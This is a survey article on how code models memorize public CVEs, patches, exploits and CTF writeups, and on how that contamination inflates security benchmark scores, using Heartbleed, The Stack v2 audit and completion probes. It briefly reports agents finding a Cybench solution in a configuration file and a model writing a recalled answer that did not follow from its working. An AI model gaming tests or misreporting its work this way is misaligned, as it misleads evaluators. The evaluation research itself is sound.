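# Memorization of public CVEs, security patches and exploit writeups by code models

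## Known vulnerabilities as test questions, and what it means to memorize them

Code models are large language models trained on source code as well as ordinary prose. Programmers use them to write software, and security researchers use them to find and repair flaws and to check whether an attacker could exploit those flaws. Researchers mostly test how well a model does this security work on vulnerabilities that people have already found and fixed, because a grader can then compare the model's answer with a known correct one. The correct answer is usually also on the public internet, often in many copies, and much of the models' training text comes from there. A good score may therefore come from analysis, from having seen the solution in training, or from both, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

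### How a vulnerability becomes public

The history of Heartbleed is unusually well dated. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, a cryptographic library that many web servers use to encrypt their traffic. One extension of the encryption protocol lets a computer send a short "heartbeat" message, which the other side echoes to show that the connection is alive. The message includes a field giving its length, but OpenSSL did not check it against the message's actual length. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent many thousands, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent server memory, which might include passwords and private keys. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues) reports that the flawed code was added to OpenSSL on 31 December 2011 and released to users on 14 March 2012. It estimates that 24–55% of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable when the flaw became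 public two years later.

Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw in March 2014, and Google told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. Codenomicon, a security firm, found it independently a day later.

Heartbleed is also known as CVE-2014-0160. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one known vulnerability in a particular piece of software. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a category of weakness to which many CVEs belong. *LLMs in Software Security* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of use-after-free, where a program keeps using memory it has already released. Heartbleed is a buffer over-read, meaning that the program reads past the end of the data it should be reading. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) keeps a page for each CVE. The one-sentence description on Heartbleed's page, *CVE-2014-0160 Detail*, includes the affected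 versions, the type of flaw and the two source files at fault, d1_both.c and t1_lib.c. The page also has a long list of links, including the fix and several working exploits.

A developer patch is a code change that a project's maintainers made to fix a vulnerability. In *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, Henson (2014) put the same test into both files. The test adds up the lengths of the declared payload, the header and the padding, and drops the message if the total exceeds the length of the data received. The patch is dated 5 April. Its commit message, the note that programmers attach to a change, describes the flaw in one sentence and gives the CVE number. OpenSSL released the corrected version and a security advisory on 7 April.

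A proof of concept (PoC) is an input that triggers a vulnerability, often crashing the program. For Heartbleed, a single malformed heartbeat request is enough, and it leaks memory without causing a crash. Durumeric and colleagues saw the first attempts at exploitation less than 24 hours after disclosure. A writeup is a published explanation of how someone exploited a vulnerability or solved a security puzzle. Heartbleed has many, including NYU lecture notes that take students through the leak and the recovery of private keys from it.

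The fix and its message have been copied several times. Langley (2014), in *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, imported both into BoringSSL, Google's offshoot of OpenSSL. The import cites an OpenSSL commit with a different identifier from Henson's, so OpenSSL's own history holds the fix at least twice. The European standards body ETSI hosts another copy of Henson's *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, which shows that the commit also added the explanatory sentence from its message to the project's change log. Anyone who collects public code on a large scale will therefore collect that sentence repeatedly.

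### From the record to a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The public record of a CVE can supply several kinds of task, and a memorized answer looks different in each.

The simplest type of test question is labelling. Sheng and colleagues define it as taking a piece of code, usually one function, and returning 1 if it is vulnerable and 0 if it is safe. The heartbeat function would be a 1 before the patch and a 0 afterwards. Because the answer is a single bit, a remembered answer looks the same as a reasoned one or a lucky guess. Testing the model on the patched version can reveal memorization, because a model that recalls only that the function once had a CVE will label the patched code vulnerable too. *OpenAnt* (2026), which describes a system for finding vulnerabilities with language models, warns that high accuracy on public datasets may reflect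 memorization. It also cites an earlier study in which 20–71% of the labels in common vulnerability datasets were wrong. A model that agrees with a wrong label probably didn't reach its answer by analysing the code, though it may have learned a quirk of the dataset rather than memorized the item.

Locating the flaw is harder, since the model must identify the lines at fault. If a benchmark treats the lines changed by the patch as the right answer, a memorized answer will include the patch's incidental changes. Henson's patch moved the lines that read the message type and length below an unrelated logging call. The error was a missing check rather than anything in those lines, so a model that flags exactly those lines may be remembering the diff. Recall can raise scores. *RustMizan* (2026), a benchmark of Rust vulnerabilities, deliberately trained three small open models on its own test items,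 and all three then scored higher at detection.

In patch-writing tasks, the model must repair flawed code, and graders test the repair with a PoC, the project's tests, or both. A memorized answer is the developer's patch, and the evidence of memorization is that the model repeats the patch's incidental choices. Henson's length check adds 1, 2, the payload length and 16. Repeating that sum proves little, because the surrounding code already adds up the same parts and any competent programmer would copy it. But the check writes 16 as a number even though the function already stores it in a variable named "padding", and it ends with the comment "silently discard per RFC 6520 sec. 4". A model would be unlikely to write both without having seen the patch. *PatchBench* (2026) cautions that models trained on historical fixes can produce very similar ones without reasoning about the cause of the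 flaw.

Reproducing a crash is a task for an agent, a model run in a loop with tools such as a shell and a compiler. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 such tasks, built from vulnerabilities that Google's automated testing service OSS-Fuzz found in 188 open-source projects. The agent must build a proof of concept (PoC). The grader runs the PoC on the unpatched and patched versions of the program, both compiled with runtime checks that stop execution at an illegal memory access. The PoC passes if it crashes only the unpatched version. A remembered answer could be the original test file, byte for byte, or partial knowledge, such as which field of which file format to corrupt.

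CyberGym has four levels of help, which affect how much an agent gains from having memorized a patch. At level 0 the agent gets only the code. Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, level 2 adds a trace of the crash, and level 3 adds the developer's patch. An agent that remembers the patch has a large advantage at level 0 but none at level 3, where every agent is given it.

The remaining type of question comes from capture the flag (CTF) contests, in which solving a security challenge yields a secret string, the flag. If the challenge comes from a past contest, a model may remember the flag itself or the steps in somebody's writeup. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) uses the CTF format for 33 tasks, 11 of them built on real CVEs from 2014 to 2024, including Heartbleed. It includes a CVE only if Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit, already contained an exploit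 for it. The benchmark places its own flags in the target machines, so a model that remembered a CVE could know how to exploit it but would not know the flag. This protection weakens with time because the benchmark's files are public and the paper prints one flag in full in a worked example.

The newer *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) combines these tasks, asking agents to find, trigger and patch vulnerabilities across 920 instances. In *ExploitGym* (2026), the agent starts with the patch and a triggering input and must turn them into a real attack. A second agent then reads the run's log to check, among other things, that the first did not simply reproduce a known public exploit.

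### Exposure, memory and skill

Four different things can lie behind the remark that a model "knew" a vulnerability already.

Exposure is the presence of a test item or its answer in a model's training data, whether or not the model can recall it. Outsiders can rarely confirm exposure. *PatchBench* notes that nobody has published the training data of proprietary models. Outsiders mostly infer exposure from dates, using the model's knowledge cutoff, which is the date after which its developer says the training data contain little or nothing. *JavaVulBench* (2026) sorts its test CVEs by whether they were published before or after each model's cutoff. Heartbleed predates the cutoff of every model in current use by many years.

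Exposure becomes contamination when it threatens the validity of a test. According to *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), this happens when prior access lets a system reach its score by some route other than the ability the test claims to measure. The paper distinguishes leakage of the test item from leakage of the material behind it, and gives cybersecurity as one example of the latter. A new set of Heartbleed questions, for instance, can be contaminated even if its author has shown it to nobody, because the advisory and the patch were already public. The paper treats separately the case of an agent that finds the answer during the test, on the web or in the version history of the code it is working on. That agent's score is also untrustworthy, but not because of memorization.

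Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce specific training content that it could not infer from the prompt. In the strict form, the model outputs the text verbatim, for example Henson's comment or the flag from an old contest.

Recalling a fact is a looser form of memorization, as an early experiment shows. In *Chatbots As Fluent Polyglots*, Noever and Williams (2023) pasted some lines of OpenSSL's heartbeat code into ChatGPT, without naming the bug, and asked what they might do. ChatGPT identified the extension and added that it had been found to have a vulnerability through which a crafted message could expose server memory. The snippet does not contain this fact about OpenSSL's past. Its lines build the reply, and Henson's patch left them unchanged in t1_lib.c, so they are the same in the vulnerable and repaired versions.

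A memorized fact about a vulnerability can be enough for full marks on a labelling task but help very little with other tasks. In *ChatGPT for Digital Forensic Investigation* (2023), ChatGPT could explain Heartbleed in detail and describe how to detect it. But it missed the attack when given an actual malformed heartbeat packet, and it misidentified the packet's type in all 100 attempts. More recently, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, gave three agent systems the CVE number of each of 20 known vulnerabilities and a live target to attack. The best combination of system and model solved half the tasks within three attempts. The models were GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, both well behind today's, so the result is weak evidence about current ability. It does show that the CVE number and whatever these models associated with it were often not enough to produce a working exploit.

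The last of the four is general knowledge of a weakness class, such as knowing that a program should never trust a length field in outside input. A model may have learned this from Heartbleed and many similar bugs, but it can apply the knowledge to code that nobody has examined yet, which is what a security test is meant to measure. The 2023 forensic study also gives an example of this. ChatGPT's training data ended in 2021, so it did not recognise an attack on Microsoft Office that had become public in 2022, but it read the log file correctly and picked out the suspicious entries.

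So exposure, verbatim memorization and recall of facts threaten the validity of a test on a particular item, but general knowledge does not. Angulo and colleagues, however, also count it as contamination when the pattern of a new question is so familiar that a model can skip the reasoning the question was meant to require. For security work, this seems to be a problem only if the test is presented as measuring reasoning from scratch, since human analysts also find most bugs by recognising their type.

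### Why repeated text comes back

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, training adjusts the model so as to lower

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. The sum is small when the model finds each next token unsurprising.

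A model can predict most tokens from general patterns. In any C program, for example, a closing bracket is very likely after an opening bracket and a condition. But general patterns can't predict a contest flag, a commit identifier or the words "per RFC 6520 sec. 4". The model can lower the sum at those places only by storing something about that particular text. If the text occurs once among billions of documents, training pushes the model only slightly to store it. If it occurs in fifty repositories and the developer has not removed the duplicates, its sum counts fifty times, so the push is stronger. A famous patch is therefore much more likely to be memorized than an obscure one.

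The same formula explains why a model can memorize a text and still fail to produce it. The model learns which token is likely to follow the preceding ones, so its recall of a text depends on the context in which the text appeared during training. If the prompt is a plain English question about how OpenSSL fixed Heartbleed, the most likely continuation is a paraphrase of some news article. The opening lines of the repaired heartbeat function, copied exactly from the source file, might instead lead the model to reproduce the check and its comment. Failure to recite a patch in response to one prompt therefore doesn't show that the model hasn't learned it. Most benchmarks provide the original source file, and so may unintentionally supply the better cue.

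### How much of the score is recall

None of this settles how much memorization raises published scores. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) accepts that memorization may contribute to patching scores but argues that it doesn't fully explain them. Many patches in that study stopped the PoC but failed the project's own tests, whereas a model reciting the developer patch should stop the PoC and pass the tests. This is a good argument against verbatim copying of whole patches, but a weaker one against recall of facts, since a model that remembered only which function was at fault could skip the search and still write a poor repair. The study also found that changing the benchmark's setup without changing the model could shift results on C and C++ code by 20 points, so an unexpectedly high score may not be due to memorization.

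The open question is therefore how much of a measured security score comes from recall, on which tasks and for which models. Researchers use the term "inflation" for the difference between the score a model got and the score it would have got without having seen the answers. Nobody outside the company can observe that second score for a commercial model, because no copy of the model exists that was trained without the public record of Heartbleed and later CVEs.

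## How vulnerable code, fixes and writeups enter training data

The routes into training data are easiest to follow in a public dataset. The Stack v2 is the largest public collection of code for training language models. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe how they built it and trained the three open StarCoder2 models on it.

### From repositories to a training set

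Their main source was Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code. Its crawlers copy code from hosting sites such as GitHub, from Linux distributions and from package collections, according to *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment* (2024). *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) reports that the archive held over 14 billion distinct source files in February 2023. The archive keeps the whole development history of each project and can reconstruct a repository that its owner has deleted. If someone publishes an exploit and later takes it down, a copy may therefore remain in the archive.

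Lozhkov and colleagues used only a small part of that history. They took the newest archived state of each GitHub repository's main branch, which gives one version of each file. A repository that had applied Henson's Heartbleed patch would contribute the repaired heartbeat function but not the commit message with the CVE number.

Fixes also enter training data as pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project and usually include a title, a description and discussion. Lozhkov and colleagues turned each one into a single document containing the original code (usually just the lines around the change, but the whole file in one case out of five), followed by the changed lines and the reviewers' comments. For a security fix, this document can contain the explanation, the flawed code and the repair. But the team kept only 3.3 million of about 300 million pull requests. They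 took about 100 from any repository that had more than 1,000, so a fix in a large project had less than a one-in-ten chance of selection.

Issue threads, where users report crashes and maintainers discuss them, supplied another 11 billion tokens, and Stack Overflow supplied 10 billion. Programming blogs and tutorials came from existing web crawls. CTF writeups can enter through those crawls or through GitHub, where many players keep theirs as Markdown files. The training set for the largest StarCoder2 model had 81 million Markdown files. Advisories and NVD pages are ordinary web pages, so they are more likely to reach models whose developers crawl the web broadly.

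The cleaning steps removed little of this. An antivirus scan deleted 59,442 files, or 0.009% of those scanned. Another filter dropped any file with an encoded string longer than 1,024 characters, which would remove exploit scripts with long embedded payloads. The crashing inputs that CyberGym requires are often binary files, which a collection of source code leaves out. Training data of this kind is therefore more likely to include a developer's patch than the original PoC.

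### The audit of The Stack v2

Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, measured how much of the dataset was out of date. Git, the version-control system that most of these projects use, identifies each version of a file by a hash calculated from its contents, so identical files have the same hash in every project. Jahanshahi and Mockus looked up the dataset's hashes in World of Code, a research database of nearly all public version histories. For each commit, the database records the hash of every changed file before and after the change. If a file in the dataset matched a "before" hash from any project, a newer version existed.

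The commit message then served as evidence of why the file had changed. Words such as "fix", "bug" or "error" marked a bug fix, and a CVE number marked a security fix. The percentages form a chain, each a share of the group above it:

| | Full set | Deduplicated set | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct files | 582.9 million | 87.2 million | |
| Files with a newer version | 17.30% | 10.18% | all files |
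| Files changed by a bug-fix commit | 17.31% | 14.36% | files with a newer version |
| Files changed by a commit naming a CVE | 2.36% | 1.88% | files changed by a bug-fix commit |

The 2.36% applies to only a small part of the dataset, so multiplying down the column gives about 0.07% of the full dataset, or some 400,000 files. This figure is rough because the percentages come from samples of one in 128, and the lower two rows come from a sample of commits, in which a file that many projects changed is more likely to appear. For the deduplicated set, the same multiplication gives about 24,000 files. Jahanshahi and Mockus also counted that set in full and found 19,944 files, changed by 11,907 commits that named 6,947 different CVEs.

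The audit describes these files as vulnerable to the 6,947 CVEs, which assumes that every file changed by such a commit was flawed. In the sample from the full set, 845 commits changed 20,765 files, about 25 each. Many of those files probably had no flaw and changed only because a whole library was upgraded. The assumption is safer for the deduplicated set, which has fewer than two files per commit. The method also undercounts, because it misses every fix whose commit message doesn't give a CVE number. The audit shows that the data contained a lot of flawed code, but it did not test whether any model had memorized it.

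### Why both versions are there

If the builders took the newest state of every repository, the old versions must come mostly from copies. Programmers often paste a library's source into their own project (vendoring) or fork a repository and then abandon it. When the original project repairs a flaw, these copies stay unpatched. Half of the commits that updated the dataset's files date from June 2020 or earlier, more than three years before the September 2023 edition of the archive that Lozhkov and colleagues used.

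Copying also makes exposure hard to trace. About 15% of the files in the full set occur in more than one project, and for two-thirds of those the dataset lists a different project from the one where the file first appeared. Searching the dataset for OpenSSL by name could therefore miss copies of its code in other repositories. Copying also means that excluding a project doesn't reliably exclude its bugs. Lozhkov and colleagues excluded code under copyleft licences, which require derived works to stay open, yet Jahanshahi and Mockus traced about 2.9 million files to projects with restrictive licences.

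Nobody seems to have counted whether flawed or fixed versions are more common overall. The fixed version should be more common in a project's own repository, since any snapshot taken after the repair contains it. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *BenchChecker* that over half the patches from six bug-fixing benchmarks were still in place in the projects' repositories. But if thousands of projects have copied a library into their own repositories, its flawed version may well be more common in a raw crawl.

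A model trained on a fix can still reproduce the bug, because the vulnerable and patched versions of a function are identical up to the point where the patch begins. Which version the model generates from there depends partly on the proportion of each in its training data. Suppose the data contains fifty copies of a function without a length check and ten with it. Given the opening lines, a model that has learned those frequencies exactly will continue with the flawed version five times in six.

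Deduplication changes the proportion. Lozhkov and colleagues broke each file into overlapping sequences of five tokens and compared the resulting sets, $A$ and $B$, by their Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Deduplication treated files with a similarity of about 0.7 or more as duplicates and kept one. Suppose a patch inserts 50 tokens in one place in a 10,000-token file. If no five-token sequence repeats, the original has 9,996 of them. The insertion removes four and adds 54, so the two versions share 9,992 of 10,050 distinct sequences, a similarity of about 0.99. The vulnerable and fixed versions therefore count as duplicates, and only one stays in the dataset.

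Deduplication keeps the file from the repository with more stars and forks, and breaks ties by choosing the later commit date. That file will usually come from the official repository and so be the fixed version. The 19,944 files in the deduplicated set are exceptions. Some may come from popular projects that vendored an old library and never updated it, and others may be copies edited so heavily that they no longer matched the original.

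Deduplication weakens memorization by removing repeats, but the method compares whole documents, so the same repaired function can remain in a very different file, a pull request and a blog post. Lozhkov and colleagues also trained for up to five passes over the data, so the models saw even unique files several times. In half of the training examples, they put the repository's name and the file paths before the code. A benchmark prompt that includes both may therefore be a strong cue for recall.

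### Benchmarks as training text

People also repost the benchmarks. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 software-engineering benchmarks with the training data of the first StarCoder model. Software flagged nearly 6,700 pairs of similar texts, and human reviewers confirmed 1,950 as duplicates. The training data contained all 40 programs in QuixBugs, a small set of bug-fixing exercises, and 10.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real GitHub issues. It also contained 2 of the 121 items in SecurityEval, which tests whether models write secure code. For benchmarks in C and C++, the languages of most vulnerability datasets, the average leakage rate was 0.7%.

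The 0.7% figure can miss benchmark functions that appear in the training data inside much larger files, including their original source files. The software compared whole benchmark items with whole training files, using the same kind of similarity score and again a threshold of 0.7. A 50-line function inside a 2,000-line source file scores around 0.03, far below that threshold. The figure is better read as the rate at which people had reposted benchmark items as separate files.

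A reposted dataset adds the label "vulnerable" next to the function, which the original repository lacks. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) reports duplicated code within four widely used datasets, BigVul, CVEFixes, CodeXGLUE and DiverseVul, so the same vulnerability can be in both the training and the test portion. Benchmark files can also contain answers by accident. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, discovered that agents had found a solution to a task in Cybench, a CTF benchmark, in one of the benchmark's configuration files. The agents found it during the test, but a public file like that could also end up in a crawl for training data.

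### Why the disclosure date is a poor guide

Comparing a CVE's publication date with a model's knowledge cutoff is a crude test of exposure, because the flawed code, the fix and the CVE record become public at different times. Any crawl of OpenSSL in the two years before Heartbleed's disclosure could have collected the flawed code.

In open-source projects, the fix often reaches the public repository before the CVE record appears, sometimes by months. If a model's training data ends between the two dates, the vulnerability counts as unseen when judged by its disclosure date, but the data may already include the repaired file, with nothing to mark the change as a security fix. A model asked to write the patch may therefore have seen the answer. The exposure matters less when the task is to label code as vulnerable, because no one had yet called the old version vulnerable. The fix date is therefore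 the better guide for patching tests, while the disclosure date is more defensible for detection tests.

An early disclosure date doesn't prove that a model was exposed to the material. The archive may have last copied the repository long before the dataset was built, and the filters may have dropped the file or the pull request. Researchers can be certain about exposure only when the test material is newer than the model. Anthropic's *cyber competitions*, an account of entering its Claude models in live security contests, argues that Claude could not have seen the answers in training because the challenges were new.

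### Closed models and canary strings

An audit like that of Jahanshahi and Mockus requires a list of the training files, which developers of closed models don't publish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models. *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data for the later Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. Outsiders can't tell whether the data for such models include commit histories, how many copies of a patch survived deduplication, or whether the developer used old CVEs as practice tasks. The synthetic text could also contain a patch that another model had memorized.

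Developers have said more about how they filter out benchmarks. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, had more than 40% of their 20-token sequences overlap with a benchmark, or contained certain canary strings.

A canary string is a unique run of characters that authors put into a benchmark's files so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training data. If a model can recite the string, its training data included some text containing it. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that this exclusion works only if developers know about the strings and act on them.

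*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro reliably outputs the canary string from BIG-bench, a large general benchmark, and infers that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. This inference is too strong, because the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation, and the model could have learned it there. A follow-up post, *reasons to care about canary strings*, adds that Claude Opus 4.5 can recite the string too. According to the follow-up, Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company doesn't filter on canaries and instead removes text that contains benchmark questions, whether or not it carries a canary. The Opus 4.5 result is harder to explain, because Anthropic says it filtered on that string.

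Anthropic concedes that its filters missed rephrased questions from the AIME, a school mathematics contest, which stayed in the training data along with official solutions and answers written by models. On one question, Opus 4.5 reached the fraction 27,903/32,768 and was supposed to add the numerator and denominator. Instead it wrote 237, the correct answer, which did not follow from its working. Published logs of agents attempting security benchmarks could leak answers in the same way.

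Neither company's statement mentions a security benchmark. The Mythos Preview card reports results on Cybench and CyberGym, but its section on contamination discusses three other evaluations. Canaries would do little to keep the answers to CVE-based tests out of training data. CyberGym's developers can add canaries to their own files, but the patches also appear without canaries in the projects' repositories, in forks and in vendored copies. A model developer would have to discard the projects' current source code to filter out the answers by matching text.

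## Completion probes: asking for what only memory could supply

Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's training files, but they can test the model with completion probes. A completion probe gives the model part of an item and asks for another part that it could produce only from memory. If the model produces that part, some copy of the text was in its training data, whatever the developer has published about that data.

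### How a probe works

The tester picks a cue, such as a CVE number, a bug report or the code just above a fix, and withholds something that nobody could work out from the cue. Because models usually generate text with some randomness, the tester samples several outputs and compares each one with the original. The tester then compares the hit rate with the rate expected from guessing alone.

Take an invented example. An image library has a function that copies tiles from a file into a buffer and trusts the file's own count of them. The developers fix it by adding two lines:

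```c
if (ntiles > 1187)
    return -1;
```

Nothing earlier in the file gives the number 1187. The tester prompts a model with the file up to `if (ntiles >` and samples 20 completions, of which six continue with 1187. To estimate the guessing rate, the tester writes some new functions with equally arbitrary limits, which no model can have seen, and finds that the model hits the right number 1% of the time. The probability of six or more hits by luck is then

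$$\sum_{k=6}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.01^{k}\,0.99^{20-k}\approx 3\times 10^{-8}.$$

Suppose the tester had withheld `return -1;` instead, and the model wrote it in 14 of 20 samples. That is more than twice as many hits, but the line is so common that the model might write it after 60% of such checks in code it has never seen. Guessing would then give 14 or more hits a quarter of the time, so the result doesn't show that the model memorized the line. The best targets are arbitrary details, such as a constant, an oddly worded comment or a contest flag.

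### The Copilot study of 2022

GitHub's Copilot suggests the next lines of code as a programmer types. In 2022 it ran on Codex, a descendant of GPT-3. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) asked in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* whether Copilot would repeat the mistakes of human programmers. Their set-up was close to a completion probe, although they weren't looking for memorization.

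They started from the BigVul dataset of C and C++ vulnerabilities, kept the fixes that changed a single block of one file, and used 153 of the most recent, published from 2017 to 2019. For each one, they deleted the flawed lines and everything after them, then accepted Copilot's first code suggestion. They sorted the suggestions by whether they exactly matched the original flaw, the original fix, or neither. Three graduate students then reviewed the 87 that matched neither, without knowing which version was flawed, and moved 24 of them into one of the other two groups.

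| Copilot's suggestion | Exact match | After manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Original flaw | 35 (22.9%) | 51 (33.3%) |
| Original fix | 31 (20.3%) | 39 (25.5%) |
| Neither | 87 (56.8%) | 63 (41.2%) |

The results varied by type of weakness. For improper input validation (CWE-20), every Copilot suggestion that matched either the flawed or the fixed code matched the flawed code. For integer overflows and null-pointer dereferences, Copilot wrote roughly three fixes for every two flaws. These ratios are based on small numbers, since the comparison included any type with at least three matches.

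Some of this variation probably comes from what counted as reproducing the flaw. When the flaw was a missing check, Copilot only had to write the next line of the original code to reproduce it. In the study's example of CWE-20, the fix added one line, and Copilot wrote the line that came after it. The study's example of a successful fix is also weak evidence of memory. The prompt declared two variables, `device_idx` and `target_idx`, and stopped at the word "if". Copilot then checked that both matching inputs were present, as the developers' fix does, but a careful programmer might have written the same check after reading the declarations.

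Asare and colleagues found no definitive evidence of memorization, citing in part GitHub's own figure that Copilot copies snippets of more than 150 characters only 1% of the time. This isn't very persuasive, because the figure presumably describes everyday use, where most of the code is new. The study's prompts were copied exactly from old public files, which makes them about the best cue for recalling memorized code.

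The pattern over time is a better reason for doubt. Copilot reproduced the fix for 15.7% of the vulnerabilities from 2017 and 40.6% of those from 2019, while the share for which it reproduced the flaw stayed at about a third. Older fixes have had longer to spread through forks and copies, so if Copilot were only recalling fixes, the 2017 rate should be the higher one. Without a comparison set of unseen code, the study can't show whether Copilot remembered the fixes or guessed them.

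### Memory or the most natural line

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, ran a similar test on ordinary bugs with seven models, including GPT-4o and several small open ones. They took 546 bugs from Defects4J, a widely used dataset of real defects in Java projects. They gave each model the file up to the buggy line, then measured how similar the first line it wrote was to the buggy line and to the repaired one.

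If near matches are counted, the average model wrote 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones. The other 246 resembled neither version. Guessing alone could produce this even split, because the two versions often differ by a single name or operator. A line that resembles one then also resembles the other, and small incidental differences determine which is closer.

Identical lines are more informative. According to the abstract, 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, but the counts in the paper's results give 39.8% (415 of 1,043). The rate ranged from 15.0% for Gemma-7B to 82.6% for GPT-4o.

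A model may reproduce a bug exactly without having memorized it, because the buggy version may be the most natural way to write the line. In the paper's opening example, the code should take one iterator from shape `p1` and another from shape `p2`, but the original programmer took both from `p1`. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake, which anyone might make by copying the line above and forgetting to change it.

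Guo and colleagues also tested two of the models on ConDefects, a set of coding faults from October 2021 to September 2023, which the models were less likely to have seen. These shares follow from their counts:

| Model and measure | Defects4J | ConDefects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: buggy lines identical to the historical bug | 82.6% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o: all lines identical to either version | 55.5% | 17.3% |
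| Gemma-7B: buggy lines identical to the historical bug | 15.0% | 19.4% |
| Gemma-7B: all lines identical to either version | 9.5% | 13.5% |

Gemma did slightly better on the newer bugs, so their lines don't seem harder to match by chance. GPT-4o fell almost to Gemma's level. This suggests that about a fifth of a model's buggy lines will be identical to the historical bug without memorization, and that most of GPT-4o's 82.6% was recall. Guo and colleagues say the newer set confirms their earlier findings, because correct and buggy lines were again about equally common. The drop in identical lines seems more important, although the two datasets contain different kinds of code and GPT-4o may have seen some of the newer one.

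There is another sign that GPT-4o had seen Defects4J itself and not just the projects behind it. It reproduced 55.5% of the bug-prone lines in either their buggy or fixed version, but only 33.5% of ordinary lines, most of them from the same files. The other six models all did worse on bug-prone lines than on ordinary ones, even though bug-prone lines are easier to match because either version counts.

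### Why the baseline matters

The guessing rate is especially important when the withheld part is something like a file name. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models the text of a bug report and the name of the project, and asked which file the developers had changed. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from 12 Python projects, the best model was right 76% of the time. That score alone is weak evidence of memory, because models still reached up to 53% on popular projects outside the benchmark. Models can guess some answers because well-known projects name their files sensibly and some bug reports mention the file.

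In a test where the answer was harder to guess, Liang and colleagues also removed the functions that the fix had changed and asked the models to write them from the bug report and the rest of the file. Up to 35% of the five-token sequences in the models' versions matched the original, compared with at most 18% on other benchmarks.

A comparison set can mislead too. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet only the bug report. It named every file in the fix for 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but for only 12–17% of tasks in the comparison sets. Much of this gap may come from differences in the size of the fixes. When the model needed to name only one correct file, it succeeded on 73% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 34–43% of tasks in the comparison sets. On BeetleBox, one of those sets, its score rose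 from 12% to 43%, probably because fixes there touch more files, which makes it harder to name them all.

A rough correction for guessing treats each task as either recalled, and so always a hit, or guessed at the rate $g$ from the comparison set. If $m$ is the share of recalled tasks and $h$ the overall hit rate, then

$$h = m + (1-m)\,g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{h-g}{1-g}.$$

With $h = 0.73$ and $g$ between 0.34 and 0.43, $m$ is between 0.53 and 0.59. If the comparison tasks were equally easy to guess, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have recalled something useful about a little over half of the tasks.

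Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, instead varied how much of each bug report the model saw. Human experts split the report into pieces, from broad to specific. The model started with the task's identifier and a few pieces, and received more each round. After each round, the experts looked for correct details that the prompt had not yet supplied. They graded the recall as none, a file or symbol name, the logic of the repair, or actual content from the patch or tests.

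Each model Chen and colleagues tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled patch or test content on more than 18%. The 18% is firmer evidence of memorization, because they report no comparison set for this probe and the 65% includes tasks where a model only named a file or symbol. The 53% result on outside projects shows that models can often do that without having seen the task.

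### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites flawed tests and models' training on the solutions. To check for such training, OpenAI used GPT-5 to search for prompts that would draw out memorized details. It gave GPT-5 the identifier, description, developers' fix and tests for each task, and had it question three other models over 15 turns. GPT-5 could reword its request, change the model's standing instructions, or prefill the model's reply by writing its first words. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific detail the reply contained. Because GPT-5 might have given away the answers, a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks.

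OpenAI published three of these cases, some more convincing than others. Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of a task from Django, a web framework. It described a bug in username validation and produced the corrected pattern in both places, with the right line numbers. The identifier contains only a project name and a number, so all of this must have come from memory.

Claude Opus 4.5 recited a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. The developers' fix was to delete those lines, so the recitation shows that the model remembered the old source file. The model could already tell from the prompt what the change was for.

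GPT-5.2 received an identifier and half a sentence about a login bug in Django, and named the file, the method and the new condition. Its answer was close to the real fix but not identical, although OpenAI calls it exact. The model put its check at the top of the method, whereas the developers put theirs after the lines that look for a missing username elsewhere. The model's version would therefore reject some users whom the real fix lets in. The half-sentence in the prompt had also supplied half of the condition.

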